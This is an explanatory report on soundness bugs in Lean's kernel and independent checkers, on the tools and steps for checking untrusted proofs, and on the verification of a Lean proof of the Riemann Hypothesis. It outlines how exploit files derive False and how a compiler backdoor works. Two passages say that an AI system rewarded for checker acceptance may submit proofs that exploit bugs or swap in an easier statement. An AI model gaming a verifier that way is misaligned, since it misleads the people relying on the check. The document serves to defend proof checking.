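The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. For these types, the kernel creates an auxiliary copy of the inner type, such as a list. Suppose someone defines a list type that takes a second argument, a tag, which none of its constructors mention. The auxiliary copy then omits the tag. The kernel checked only the copy, so it never checked the tag, which could be an expression that makes no sense.

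Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* is a compact version of the exploit. It declares a type E with a constructor that mentions L (E w) b, where L corresponds to the tagged list, E w is the type of its elements and b is the tag. The tag is a malformed projection. A projection reads one field of a record, but this one reads a field of record type C from w, a value of an unrelated record type, W.

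A simpler example shows why that is dangerous. Suppose the first field of C must hold a proof of False, while the first field of W holds a number. Nobody can construct a record of type C, because that would require a proof of False. A record w of type W is easy to construct, for example by putting the number 5 in its first field. If the kernel lets someone read w as though it had type C, then 5 counts as a proof of False. Programmers call this type confusion. The real exploit is less direct, because it hides its bad expression in an argument of a type, but it also produces a proof of False that depends on no axioms.

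Ordinary users would not have hit this bug by accident, because Lean's elaborator checks these arguments and rejects the bad one. The exploit bypasses the elaborator by using a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and constructs Lean code, to send the declaration straight to the kernel. De Moura classifies the error as an implementation bug because Lean's logic on paper forbids the declaration.

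Nanoda checked the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the name of the record type when it checked a projection. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and a fix had appeared a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs by hiding from the official kernel an expression that the unfixed Nanoda accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner's explanation is that models capable of finding such bugs had recently become available.

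De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the attack needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users need current versions of both. His March claim still holds if read narrowly, since the newest Nanoda rejected the proof. But it offers less protection than it seemed to, because it considers bugs one at a time and a single proof can exploit several. The other well-known alternative, Carneiro's Lean4Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code.

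The bug was also entered in the CVE system, a public catalogue of software security flaws. The record appeared on 20 August as CVE-2026-72844, with a severity of 6.8 out of 10, and is reproduced in Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026). The score reflects a high impact on the integrity of data and none on its confidentiality or availability, which is reasonable because the flaw lets someone forge a theorem but not steal data. The title is less accurate, because the defect was the unchecked argument. According to the Lean Kernel Arena test, the projection is only what the attacker slipped past the checker.

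According to the same record, an attacker has to run a metaprogram inside Lean, for example by persuading someone to build a project or import a malicious library. A user who checks only the exported proof can still be fooled, because the metaprogram is only needed to create the bad declaration. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the exploit works even against users of comparator.

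The record lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected, so the bug was already in the official kernel when Stérin's search found nothing there. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a kernel is sound, especially when stronger models become available a few months later.

### Bugs in the kernel and errors around it

Issue 14484, a bug in Lean's kernel, was less dangerous than this. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July, three days before Kumar published his file. The bug concerned temporary variables. To prove "if X then Y", one assumes X and uses a temporary variable to stand for the assumed proof of X. The finished proof must not contain this variable outside the part where the assumption holds, or it would depend on an assumption that the theorem does not state. The kernel enforced this rule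 for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose contents it never unfolds.

This was a real soundness bug that let a malicious metaprogram prove anything. But the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that such a metaprogram already had cruder ways to make the system accept bad proofs. Comparator was not vulnerable. A count of kernel bugs gives issues 14484 and 14576 equal weight, although only 14576 threatened people who followed the recommended procedure.

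The string-slicing error that Trail of Bits used to write a short "proof" of Fermat's theorem was outside the kernel. The company's engineers found it while testing a new code-review method with GPT-5.6. The error affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. A developer proposed a fix for the memory-safety problem about 90 minutes after the report, and another corrected the remaining disagreement between the compiled code and the logical definition five days after the report.

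The proof relied on native_decide, which had added a false axiom to Lean's three standard ones. The kernel was correct to accept the proof, since the theorem does follow from those four axioms. Anyone who listed the theorem's axioms in Lean would have seen the added one.

That warning was missing in an earlier case. In October 2023, Carneiro showed in *soundness bug* that a Lean proof could use compiled code without any axiom appearing on its list. His program draws a random byte and returns "true" if the byte is at least 128. One lemma states that the program returns false, and another that it returns true. Lean runs the program separately for each lemma, so each has an even chance of passing, and both pass about one time in four. When both pass, together they prove False, and the list of axioms is empty. Carneiro proposed turning the feature that ran the code into an axiom, so that it would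 appear on the list.

Lean's runtime, the code that supports compiled Lean programs while they run, has also had errors. A team of AI agents had written a data-compression program in Lean and proved it correct. *who watches the watchers* describes how Gopinathan had an AI system test this program with many unusual inputs. In April 2026, the tests exposed a heap overflow in the runtime, an error in which a program writes beyond its reserved memory. The proof covered the compression program but not the runtime, which users had to trust. Such an overflow doesn't by itself yield a false theorem, so it isn't included in the counts above, but it can make a verified program fail.

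### Has a published theorem been lost?

Nobody seems to have found a false published theorem that a proof assistant accepted because of a soundness bug. Such a theorem would be hard to miss in a maintained library, because developers rerun a fixed kernel on existing libraries, and any proof that relied on the bug would fail. The theorem itself might still be true, and its author could look for another proof.

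There is more direct evidence for the most prominent recent proofs. According to Xataka, all the Lean kernels that people tried accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. De Moura told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that community members had checked it with checkers they had written themselves. These results cannot rule out a bug that all the checkers share, but nothing indicates one.

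Published proofs that only people have checked have a much worse record. Bernstein's *Proof errors* collects examples up to October 2026. In one, Semyon Alesker in 2007 retracted a theorem that the *Annals of Mathematics* had published in 1999. In another, the company Axiom Math published counterexamples in October 2026 to more than 30 claims about the classification of finite simple groups. Bernstein also cites the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who went through 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews* and judged that exactly a third of the reviewed papers contained an incorrect statement that the author had believed.

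Bergman's sample was small and he was an unusually careful reader, so his figure of a third is not an estimate for mathematics as a whole. The contrast with formal proofs is still large, because a mathematician who makes an honest mistake in one will almost always get an error message. The checker would accept the mistake only if it happened to involve a gap in the kernel. The known gaps require things that mathematicians rarely write, such as a type with 257 constructors or a meaningless argument that the elaborator would have rejected.

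### Deliberate search

This reasoning assumes that whoever writes the proof is trying to prove the theorem. Someone searching for soundness bugs starts from a flaw in the kernel and builds a file that exploits it. Because they can deliberately create the conditions that trigger the flaw, it offers little protection that those conditions would almost never arise by chance.

A bug that became known after the Collatz case illustrates this. Lean's kernel can find that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, it also kept groups of expressions it had already found equal and treated any two members of a group as equal, which would make a equal to c. But it used the groups only if the two expressions it was comparing had the same hash, a short number computed from an expression. So whether the kernel treated a and c as equal could depend on the hashes of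 the larger expressions around them.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows how to turn this into a proof of False. The file declares an inductive type, for which the kernel generates a recursor, the rule for recursion and induction. The kernel does this in two passes, and the constants in the file make the hashes match in the first pass but not in the second. In the first pass, the kernel detects that one of a constructor's arguments belongs to the type being defined, so it includes an induction hypothesis. In the second pass, it does not detect this and omits the hypothesis. The resulting recursor takes a function of four arguments but passes it only three, and the file derives False from the mismatch.

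A mathematician has no reason to choose constants that make hashes collide in one pass and differ in the next, but a program can find them by trial and error. Lean 4.33.0, the release with the five soundness fixes, still accepted both this file and the one in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*. The second file uses the same defect to make the kernel treat a type as a statement in one place and as ordinary data in another.

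Lean's developers replaced the faulty cache, but this did not block the proof of False in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"*, which does not depend on a hash collision. That proof reads a data field out of something that the kernel elsewhere treats as a proof. Since Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, two proofs with different data in that field count as equal, which leads to a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to generate a variant, which appears in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*. The variant recovers the data through the recursor, so a ban on reading the field directly would not stop it. A stricter test of what counts as a statement now blocks both. Current versions of Nanoda and Lean4Lean reject all four files, which supports de Moura's case for independent checkers.

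A second checker also helps less against someone deliberately searching for bugs than against honest mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in a million of the flawed proofs that people write in good faith. If their errors are unrelated, both accept only one in a trillion. An attacker, however, needs each checker to have a usable bug and needs one file that exploits both. If each checker independently has a usable bug with probability one half, the chance that both do is one in four. In this example, the second checker makes the attack harder, but by far less than a factor of a million.

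Someone can submit a false proof that exploits a soundness bug without intending fraud. If developers reward an AI system whenever a checker accepts its output, such a proof earns the same reward as a real one. Training can then favour whichever is easier to find, which for a famous open problem may be the false proof.

The same models also help the people who maintain checkers. Hulin, Trail of Bits and Selsam all used AI to find errors that Lean's developers then fixed. The rise in reported bugs during 2026 is therefore partly good news, since these bugs already existed and are now gone, though it doesn't show how many remain. It also means that how much a checker's acceptance of a proof counts as evidence depends on the checker's version. A statement in late July that two checkers had accepted a proof meant little if one of them was a copy of Nanoda from the week before.

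## Can a proof checker itself be proved correct or cross-checked?

In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro lists three ways to guard against mistakes in a proof checker: test it, write a second one independently, or prove it correct. He expects little from testing, because soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never considered and so never tested. A correctness proof covers every input, including those nobody has thought of. But a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 limits what such a proof can establish.

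### What Gödel's theorem rules out

A logical system is consistent if it doesn't prove False. Formal proofs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be encoded as numbers, and "there is a proof of P" becomes a statement of arithmetic. A system that can do enough arithmetic can therefore express its own consistency. Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that such a system cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent and a program can recognise its axioms. The logics of Lean, Rocq and HOL Light meet these conditions.

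If Lean's logic is consistent, nobody can prove its consistency from Lean's own axioms. Such a proof would be little evidence of consistency anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

Gödel's theorem allows a proof that a checker's code implements a stated logic, meaning that the code accepts a proof only if the rules allow every step, because this claim doesn't depend on whether the rules are consistent. The claim was false in the Collatz case, where the code accepted a declaration that the written rules forbade.

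One can also prove a logic consistent from stronger assumptions. Carneiro did this on paper for Lean 3, assuming ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with n inaccessible cardinals for every number n. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all of ZFC. Someone who doubts Lean's logic may doubt these assumptions too, but set theorists have studied them for most of a century without finding a contradiction. The argument doesn't directly apply to Lean 4, whose developers added nested inductive types and a new equality rule for records.

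One might still hope that Lean could prove something weaker than its consistency, namely "if Lean proves P, then P" for each statement P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this fails too. If a system T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. The theorem follows from Gödel's:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Then T also proves the contrapositive, "if P is false, then T does not prove P".
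2. Let T* be T with "P is false" as an extra axiom. T* proves that T does not prove P.
3. A contradiction in T* would amount to a proof of P in T. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T* is inconsistent. So T proves P.

A system can therefore justify the inference "my system proves it, so it is true" only for statements it can prove without that inference. Suppose someone shows in Lean that a fast program would find a Lean proof for every statement of some kind. It would be convenient to accept those statements without building the proofs, but Lean cannot justify the step from "a Lean proof exists" to "the statement is true". Adding that inference as an axiom gives a stronger system with the same limitation regarding its own proofs. People can instead prove directly that the program's answers are true, for example that every number it reports as prime is prime.

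### Checkers with correctness proofs

John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used it in 2006 to verify a description of its own kernel. Because of Gödel's theorem, he needed stronger axioms than those of the logic he was proving consistent. He used ordinary HOL Light to prove that the logic is consistent without its axiom of infinity, which states that an infinite set exists. To prove the full logic consistent, he added an axiom that provides a much larger infinite set. His proofs covered a model of the kernel, not the OCaml program that people run, and they left out the rules for introducing new definitions.

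Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, closes both gaps. It is a version of HOL Light for CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source program should, unless it runs out of memory. The developers combined this proof with one about the kernel to show, in HOL4, that every theorem Candle's machine code produces is true in the standard interpretation of HOL. The combined proof assumes a set theory strong enough to model the logic. CakeML, unlike OCaml, has no functions that bypass the type checker, so the result holds whatever tactics the user runs, which answers Wenzel's objection to HOL Light.

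The MetaRocq project covers the core of Rocq, whose logic is much larger than HOL. Matthieu Sozeau and his colleagues wrote a type checker in Rocq and proved, also in Rocq, that it accepts only what their formal version of the rules allows. They had to assume that computation on a well-typed expression always ends, since the checker compares expressions by computing with them and might otherwise run forever. Rocq cannot prove this assumption, because it implies that Rocq's logic is consistent. *Lean4Lean* notes that the project also exposed a bug in Rocq connected with the principle that one can drop an assumption that an expression never mentions.

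Carneiro's verification of Lean4Lean is less complete. It cannot assume that every computation in Lean ends, because Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed an expression that never finishes evaluating, and a variant makes Lean's equality check run forever. Lean4Lean therefore gives up after 1,000 nested calls to its central functions. This limit is high enough for all of Mathlib, and giving up can make the checker reject a valid proof but not accept an invalid one. Lean4Lean runs 20 to 50% slower than the official kernel.

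The intended theorem is that whenever Lean4Lean computes a type for an expression, Lean's rules give the expression that type. Carneiro has proved this for some representative functions. The rest depends on properties of the rules such as unique typing, which means that any two types of the same expression are definitionally equal. He had published a paper proof of unique typing, but one of its lemmas contained an error, so it is now a conjecture. He has also not yet specified what a valid inductive type may add to the rules, which he calls the largest remaining piece of theoretical work. The Collatz bug was in this area, so the finished part of the verification could not have ruled it out. Nor had anyone formalised the argument that Lean's logic is consistent relative to set theory, according to the abstract of a January 2026 POPL talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*.

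Carneiro kept Lean4Lean's code close to the official kernel's so that a proof about one would be evidence about the other. The two programs share the data structure for expressions. This similarity helps verification but makes Lean4Lean a poor cross-check, as the Collatz bug showed.

The strongest claim concerns con-leche, a checker written in Lean that people used on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that con-leche and Nanoda come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, and that this excludes a flaw in Lean's logic as an explanation for the result. The article gives neither the theorem nor its assumptions. The claim is doubtful for Nanoda, an ordinary Rust program that accepted a false proof as recently as July. For con-leche, it could refer to any of three theorems:

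- Everything that con-leche accepts follows from Lean's rules. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving this in Lean, but if the rules were inconsistent, con-leche could still accept a proof of False.
- con-leche never accepts a proof of False, given an additional axiom, such as one that provides infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.
- con-leche never accepts a proof of False in a file that uses at most some fixed number of universe levels. Lean can in principle prove this without a new axiom, because its higher levels contain models of the lower ones.

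Only a theorem about False would support ENTER.CO's conclusion about the logic, and only under the theorem's extra axiom or within its limit on levels. If con-leche can accept every proof the rules allow, nobody can prove the unrestricted claim in Lean from Lean's own axioms, unless Lean is inconsistent. Anyone who relies on the guarantee should read the theorem and use Lean to list the axioms it depends on.

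A related checker, con-ron, is written in Rust. A theorem about con-leche's Lean code would apply to con-ron only if someone also proved, using a formal model of Rust, that the Rust program gives the same answers.

### What remains trusted

A correctness proof replaces trust in a checker's code with trust in other things. Even for Candle, which has the most complete proof of these checkers, they include:

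- HOL4, which checked the proof, and the compiler that built HOL4
- the formal descriptions of HOL, CakeML and the processor's instructions
- the set-theoretic assumptions and HOL Light's own axioms
- the actual processor, memory and operating system

Users of a checker that reads exported files also have to trust its parser, the code that turns the file's text into expressions, unless the checker's correctness proof covers it. If the parser misread the theorem, the checker could correctly verify the wrong statement. Lean4Lean's users also rely on Lean's compiler and runtime, which a proof about Lean4Lean's source code does not cover.

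Compilers are especially hard to trust, as Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it inserts a back door. When it compiles its own source code, it inserts both additions into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the additions from the source code, and nobody reading that code will find anything wrong. A compiler could alter a proof checker in the same way so that the checker accepts one particular false theorem.

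Verifying the checker's machine code helps against this attack, but verifying only its source code doesn't. The program that checks the machine-code verification also came out of a compiler, so people eventually need something they can inspect or compare directly. The proof-carrying-code checker by Appel and his colleagues is short enough for an auditor to read its machine code. David Wheeler proposed a comparison for compilers in 2005. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If compilation is repeatable, a difference means that the suspect compiler doesn't match its source. The test misses an attack only if both compilers contain matching hidden code.

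Running several checkers written in different languages also helps, because the attacker would have to corrupt several compilers in compatible ways.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many Lean checkers on the same files. On 28 November 2026 its current round had 36 entries and 277 tests: 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a file that uses features it doesn't support, and the site counts crashes and timeouts as declining. It ranks the entries by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed on Mathlib.

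The entries include programs in C++, Rust, Haskell, COBOL, TeX and x86-64 assembly. Twenty-seven of them accepted no invalid proof. Here are some of these:

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs declined | Valid proofs rejected | Valid proofs declined | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 s |
| con-ron | Rust | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9.6 min |
| Nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
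| con-leche | Lean | 3 | 0 | 6 | 17.0 min |
| Official kernel | C++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| overfull | TeX | 17 | 0 | 50 | not completed |

The times are estimated from the number of instructions each program executed. Con-leche and con-ron declined the same nine files, which suggests a common design. Lean4Lean wrongly rejected some files, including a 1.5 GB file named navier-stokes-euler, which is inconvenient but does not make it unsound.

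The official kernel's perfect score mainly shows that it resists known attacks. Several of the 97 invalid files are exploits that people had already found, including the one for the Collatz bug, and developers fix their checkers until they reject such files. The corner cases also complicate cross-checking, because two checkers can disagree on a corner case without either being unsound.

The other nine entries accepted between one and six invalid proofs each, and six of the nine accepted the same one. If those six checkers' errors had been spread at random over the 97 tests, the chance that all six would fail the same test would be about one in six million. The six include metalean-slow and metalean-fast, which are the same version of one code base, and nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, which share a name. Even counting only one checker from each pair, the chance would be at most about one in 5,000,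 so the errors clearly weren't spread at random.

### Why separate checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts a flawed proof with probability 0.001. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. If a tenth of each checker's errors are shared, both accept it with probability of about 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, since coinciding independent errors add less than 0.000001. The second checker then reduces the risk by a factor of about ten instead of a thousand. A third checker with the same shared errors would hardly reduce it further.

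John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

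This can happen even when programmers don't copy from one another, because some inputs are harder than others, as Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained mathematically in 1985. Suppose that checkers always reject 99% of flawed proofs, but each checker accepts any of the remaining 1%, perhaps those with unusual nested types, with probability 0.1. Each checker then errs with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 overall, and both err on the same flawed proof with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. This is the same as if they shared a tenth of their errors, although here the two checkers' errors on any particular proof are independent.

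Checkers that share code are even more likely to share errors. Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "kiota"* describes kiota as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork". The page also points out that a checker can depend on the program that exported the file it checks. The file can contain facts that the exporter derived about an inductive type, including some of its computation rules. Kiota derives these again, but a checker that copies them from the file has to trust the exporter, even if the checker's own code is original.

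AI systems now write checkers too. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, an agent running in Claude Code wrote the entire checker in Vow, a new language that Paulo Matos designed for AI agents. The page describes the checker as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two of the invalid proofs, each of which at least one other checker also accepted. One program cannot show that AI-written checkers share more errors than human-written ones. But two checkers written by the same model probably reflect the same training data, which may include the source code of existing checkers, so it would be unwise to count them as independent checks until someone measures how often their errors coincide.

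All these probabilities describe flawed proofs that arise by accident, not a deliberate search for a joint error like the one in the Collatz "disproof". Such a search can be quick. The official kernel takes about 0.04 seconds on many of the arena's small test files, so one processor core can try a million files in about eleven hours. If one in a million candidates gets past both checkers, a blind search of that length should find about one. An attacker can do much better than a blind search, because the source code of many checkers and the arena's collection of past exploits are public.

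A correctness proof doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every input, including those an attacker chooses. But it doesn't cover a corrupted compiler or a mistake in the formal version of the rules, and a separately written checker might reveal either one. A verified checker paired with an unrelated unverified one is therefore better than two unverified checkers that agree.

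## How is a proof from an untrusted source checked in practice?

A proof checker reads a finished formal proof, but authors usually publish source files instead, which Lean has to run to produce the proof. If the author is a stranger or an AI system, whoever checks the result has to make sure that running the files did not tamper with the check and that the theorem in them is the one the author announced.

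### Why compiling is not enough

A Lean file compiles if the elaborator gets through it, and the kernel accepts what the elaborator sends, without an error. This is good evidence for a careful author checking their own work. In a stranger's file, several things can still be wrong:

- The proof may be unfinished. Lean only gives a warning about "sorry", so the file still compiles.
- The file may prove a different theorem, for example because it defines a familiar word such as "prime" in its own way.
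- The file may assume the hard part as an extra axiom.
- The file may contain programs that run during compilation and change how Lean reads the rest of the text, or interfere with Lean itself.
- The proof may exploit a soundness bug, as the Collatz "disproof" did.

Careless authors mostly make the first two mistakes. A hostile author can use any of the five, and so can an AI system trained with rewards for getting proofs accepted, even if nobody intended it to cheat.

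When the file is short, most of the checking can be done by reading the code. A mathematician quoted on skybrian-links received a 12-page AI-generated argument for a counterexample concerning Hopf algebras, a kind of algebraic structure. The mathematician refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, and a 1,076-line file arrived four hours later. The mathematician scanned the file for anything other than theorems, such as a command that deletes files, then took less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted the existence of a counterexample, and that the proof compiled.

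Nobody can scan a very large file like this. Reading the 17,374,215 lines of Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would take 201 days at one line per second without a break.

### The steps of a careful check

Suppose a stranger announces a Lean proof that there is no largest prime number. A careful check has seven steps.

1. Write the target statement independently. The person checking the proof puts the theorem in a file of their own, with "sorry" in place of the proof:

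```
theorem no_largest_prime :
  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := sorry
```

This means that for every natural number n there is a prime p greater than n. Fixing the statement in advance prevents the stranger from proving an easier theorem instead.

2. Build the submission in isolation. It compiles in a sandbox, a restricted environment without network access, where it cannot alter the target file or the checking tools. The project also has to fix the exact versions of Lean and of its libraries, so that other people can compile the same thing, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains to people who believe they have proved something.

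3. Export the proof as inert data. The export is a text file that lists definitions, theorems and proof objects and contains nothing to execute. Malicious programs in the source files can do no more harm after this point, though the export may still contain a false proof.

4. Replay the export in the kernel. A fresh copy of the kernel checks every declaration from the beginning. This catches anything that a program slipped into Lean's memory during compilation without the kernel's approval.

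5. Run independent checkers on the same export. This catches a proof that exploits a bug in the official kernel, unless the other checkers have usable bugs too.

6. Compare the proved statement with the target, including every definition the statement depends on. If the stranger had supplied a private version of `Nat.Prime`, the two theorems would look identical on the screen, but the comparison would fail.

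7. List the axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* names the three on which Mathlib rests. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal when one groups them into classes. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. Any other axiom on the list is an additional assumption, and a leftover "sorry" also appears there.

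The last two steps have to use the export, because a Lean session that has run the untrusted code may not correctly display the theorem's statement or list the axioms it uses.

None of the steps requires anyone to understand the proof. The steps don't establish that the target in step 1 is the right one, because every later step takes it as given.

### lean4checker, SafeVerify and comparator

Three tools automate parts of this procedure. The simplest is lean4checker. When Lean compiles a module (one source file), it stores the module's declarations in a compiled file. Lean4checker reads that file and sends the declarations to the kernel again, which is a form of step 4. It doesn't check that the theorem is the one the user wanted, so it will pass a correct proof of the wrong statement.

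SafeVerify adds the comparison. It takes two compiled files, a reference file with the target statements and a submission, and checks whether the submission implements the theorems in the reference file. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the leaderboard of PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, has used SafeVerify to check some submitted solutions. People can also use it to check the solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that ByteDance published for its AI system Seed Prover. SafeVerify's weak point is that it must load the submission's compiled file, which untrusted code helped to produce and which can contain executable code.

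In May 2025, Rute (2025) pointed out to other Lean users that SafeVerify and a similar autograder by Rob Lewis had no official support and might rely on buggy components. He proposed an official tool that would check exported proofs in a trusted kernel and track their axioms. Lean's developers have since released comparator, which covers most of the seven steps. The user supplies a file with the target statements, usually called the challenge, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, exports it, compares the statements and their definitions, checks the axioms and replays the proof in the kernel. It can also run Nanoda. It never loads the submission's compiled files outside the sandbox.

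Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts a solution only if it passes comparator, and gives no credit for readable code. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it gives AI developers a reason to optimise against a single tool.

Some tools, such as LeanParanoia, try to do without a challenge file. LeanParanoia looks for known kinds of exploit and replays the proof with lean4checker. Its developers warn in Reservoir's *LeanParanoia* that it cannot guarantee soundness, and for critical proofs they advise using a tool that compares against a reference.

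### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the distribution of prime numbers can deviate from its average.

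On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. It came with a four-page note but no version of the proof for human readers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Reviewers therefore could not begin by asking the author how the argument works, as they usually would.

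Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any result that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka lists them:

1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

The first was unusually easy here because a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a project that added it to Mathlib, along with the theory of the zeta function. Mathlib defines the hypothesis as the statement that every zero s of the zeta function has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so the definition excludes 1. Other mathematicians had written and reviewed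 this definition before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that the theorem's statement and proof were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement. According to menow.fr, its signatories had checked four points that closely match Buzzard's questions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. The checkers included the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron. Mint (2026) explains that they worked on an inert export, which isolated them from any malicious code in the source files.

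Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. The table shows the log as of 22 November, with figures from ENTER.CO, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) and the Russian article *Гипотеза Римана*.

| Check | Result on 22 November |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Rebuild on an isolated machine without a network | Identical proof file, more than 61.5 billion bytes |
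| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted |
| Nanoda, full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| Con-leche, full export | Accepted, reportedly in 3 min 15 s |
| Lean4Lean, all modules | Accepted, five of them after a rerun |
| Compare five main theorems with their targets | Match, according to two tools |
| List the axioms | Only Lean's three standard ones |
| Official kernel, full export | Still running |
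| End-to-end check | Still running |

The identical rebuild rules out a file that someone altered after the first build, and a build that secretly downloaded something. It doesn't rule out malicious code in the source, which would behave the same way on both machines. The export and the independent checkers guard against such code.

The five Lean4Lean reruns are harmless. Sutherland only raised the checker's limit on computation steps, which cannot make it accept a false proof.

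The time for con-leche is harder to believe. Nanoda took about nine times as long as con-leche while using 80 processor threads, yet the two checkers need almost the same computing time for Mathlib on the Lean Kernel Arena. Only HeadTopics gives con-leche's time, which may be a mistake or may have been measured differently, but the proof's correctness does not depend on it.

The official kernel's unfinished run is less worrying than it sounds. When the kernel checks a single module, it takes the theorems from imported modules as already checked. If every module passes and each check used the same versions of the imported files, the whole proof is covered. A single pass over the export doesn't depend on matching file versions, and Nanoda and con-leche had each already completed one.

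According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested the meaning of the theorem by examining whether it could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. A definition with a subtle error would probably fail this test.

Some reports overstated what Alpöge had proved. The theorems in Sutherland's log cover the original hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function in which a repeating pattern of coefficients multiplies the terms 1/nˢ. Mathematicians call this extension the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", but they sometimes use the same name for a version about much broader families of functions, which the proof does not cover. The joint statement certified only the original hypothesis.

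The process took about a day for the joint statement and two for the log. Hindustan Times had expected the checks to take weeks.

### Understanding the proof and awarding the prize

Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero", Xataka reports. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says the computer is far stricter than he is, so a proof it accepts will very probably satisfy him too, but he still has to work to understand it.

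That work has started. Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations whose required length Claude worked out. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation by 22 November, unwire.hk reports. But in December no journal had yet published a complete account for human readers, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

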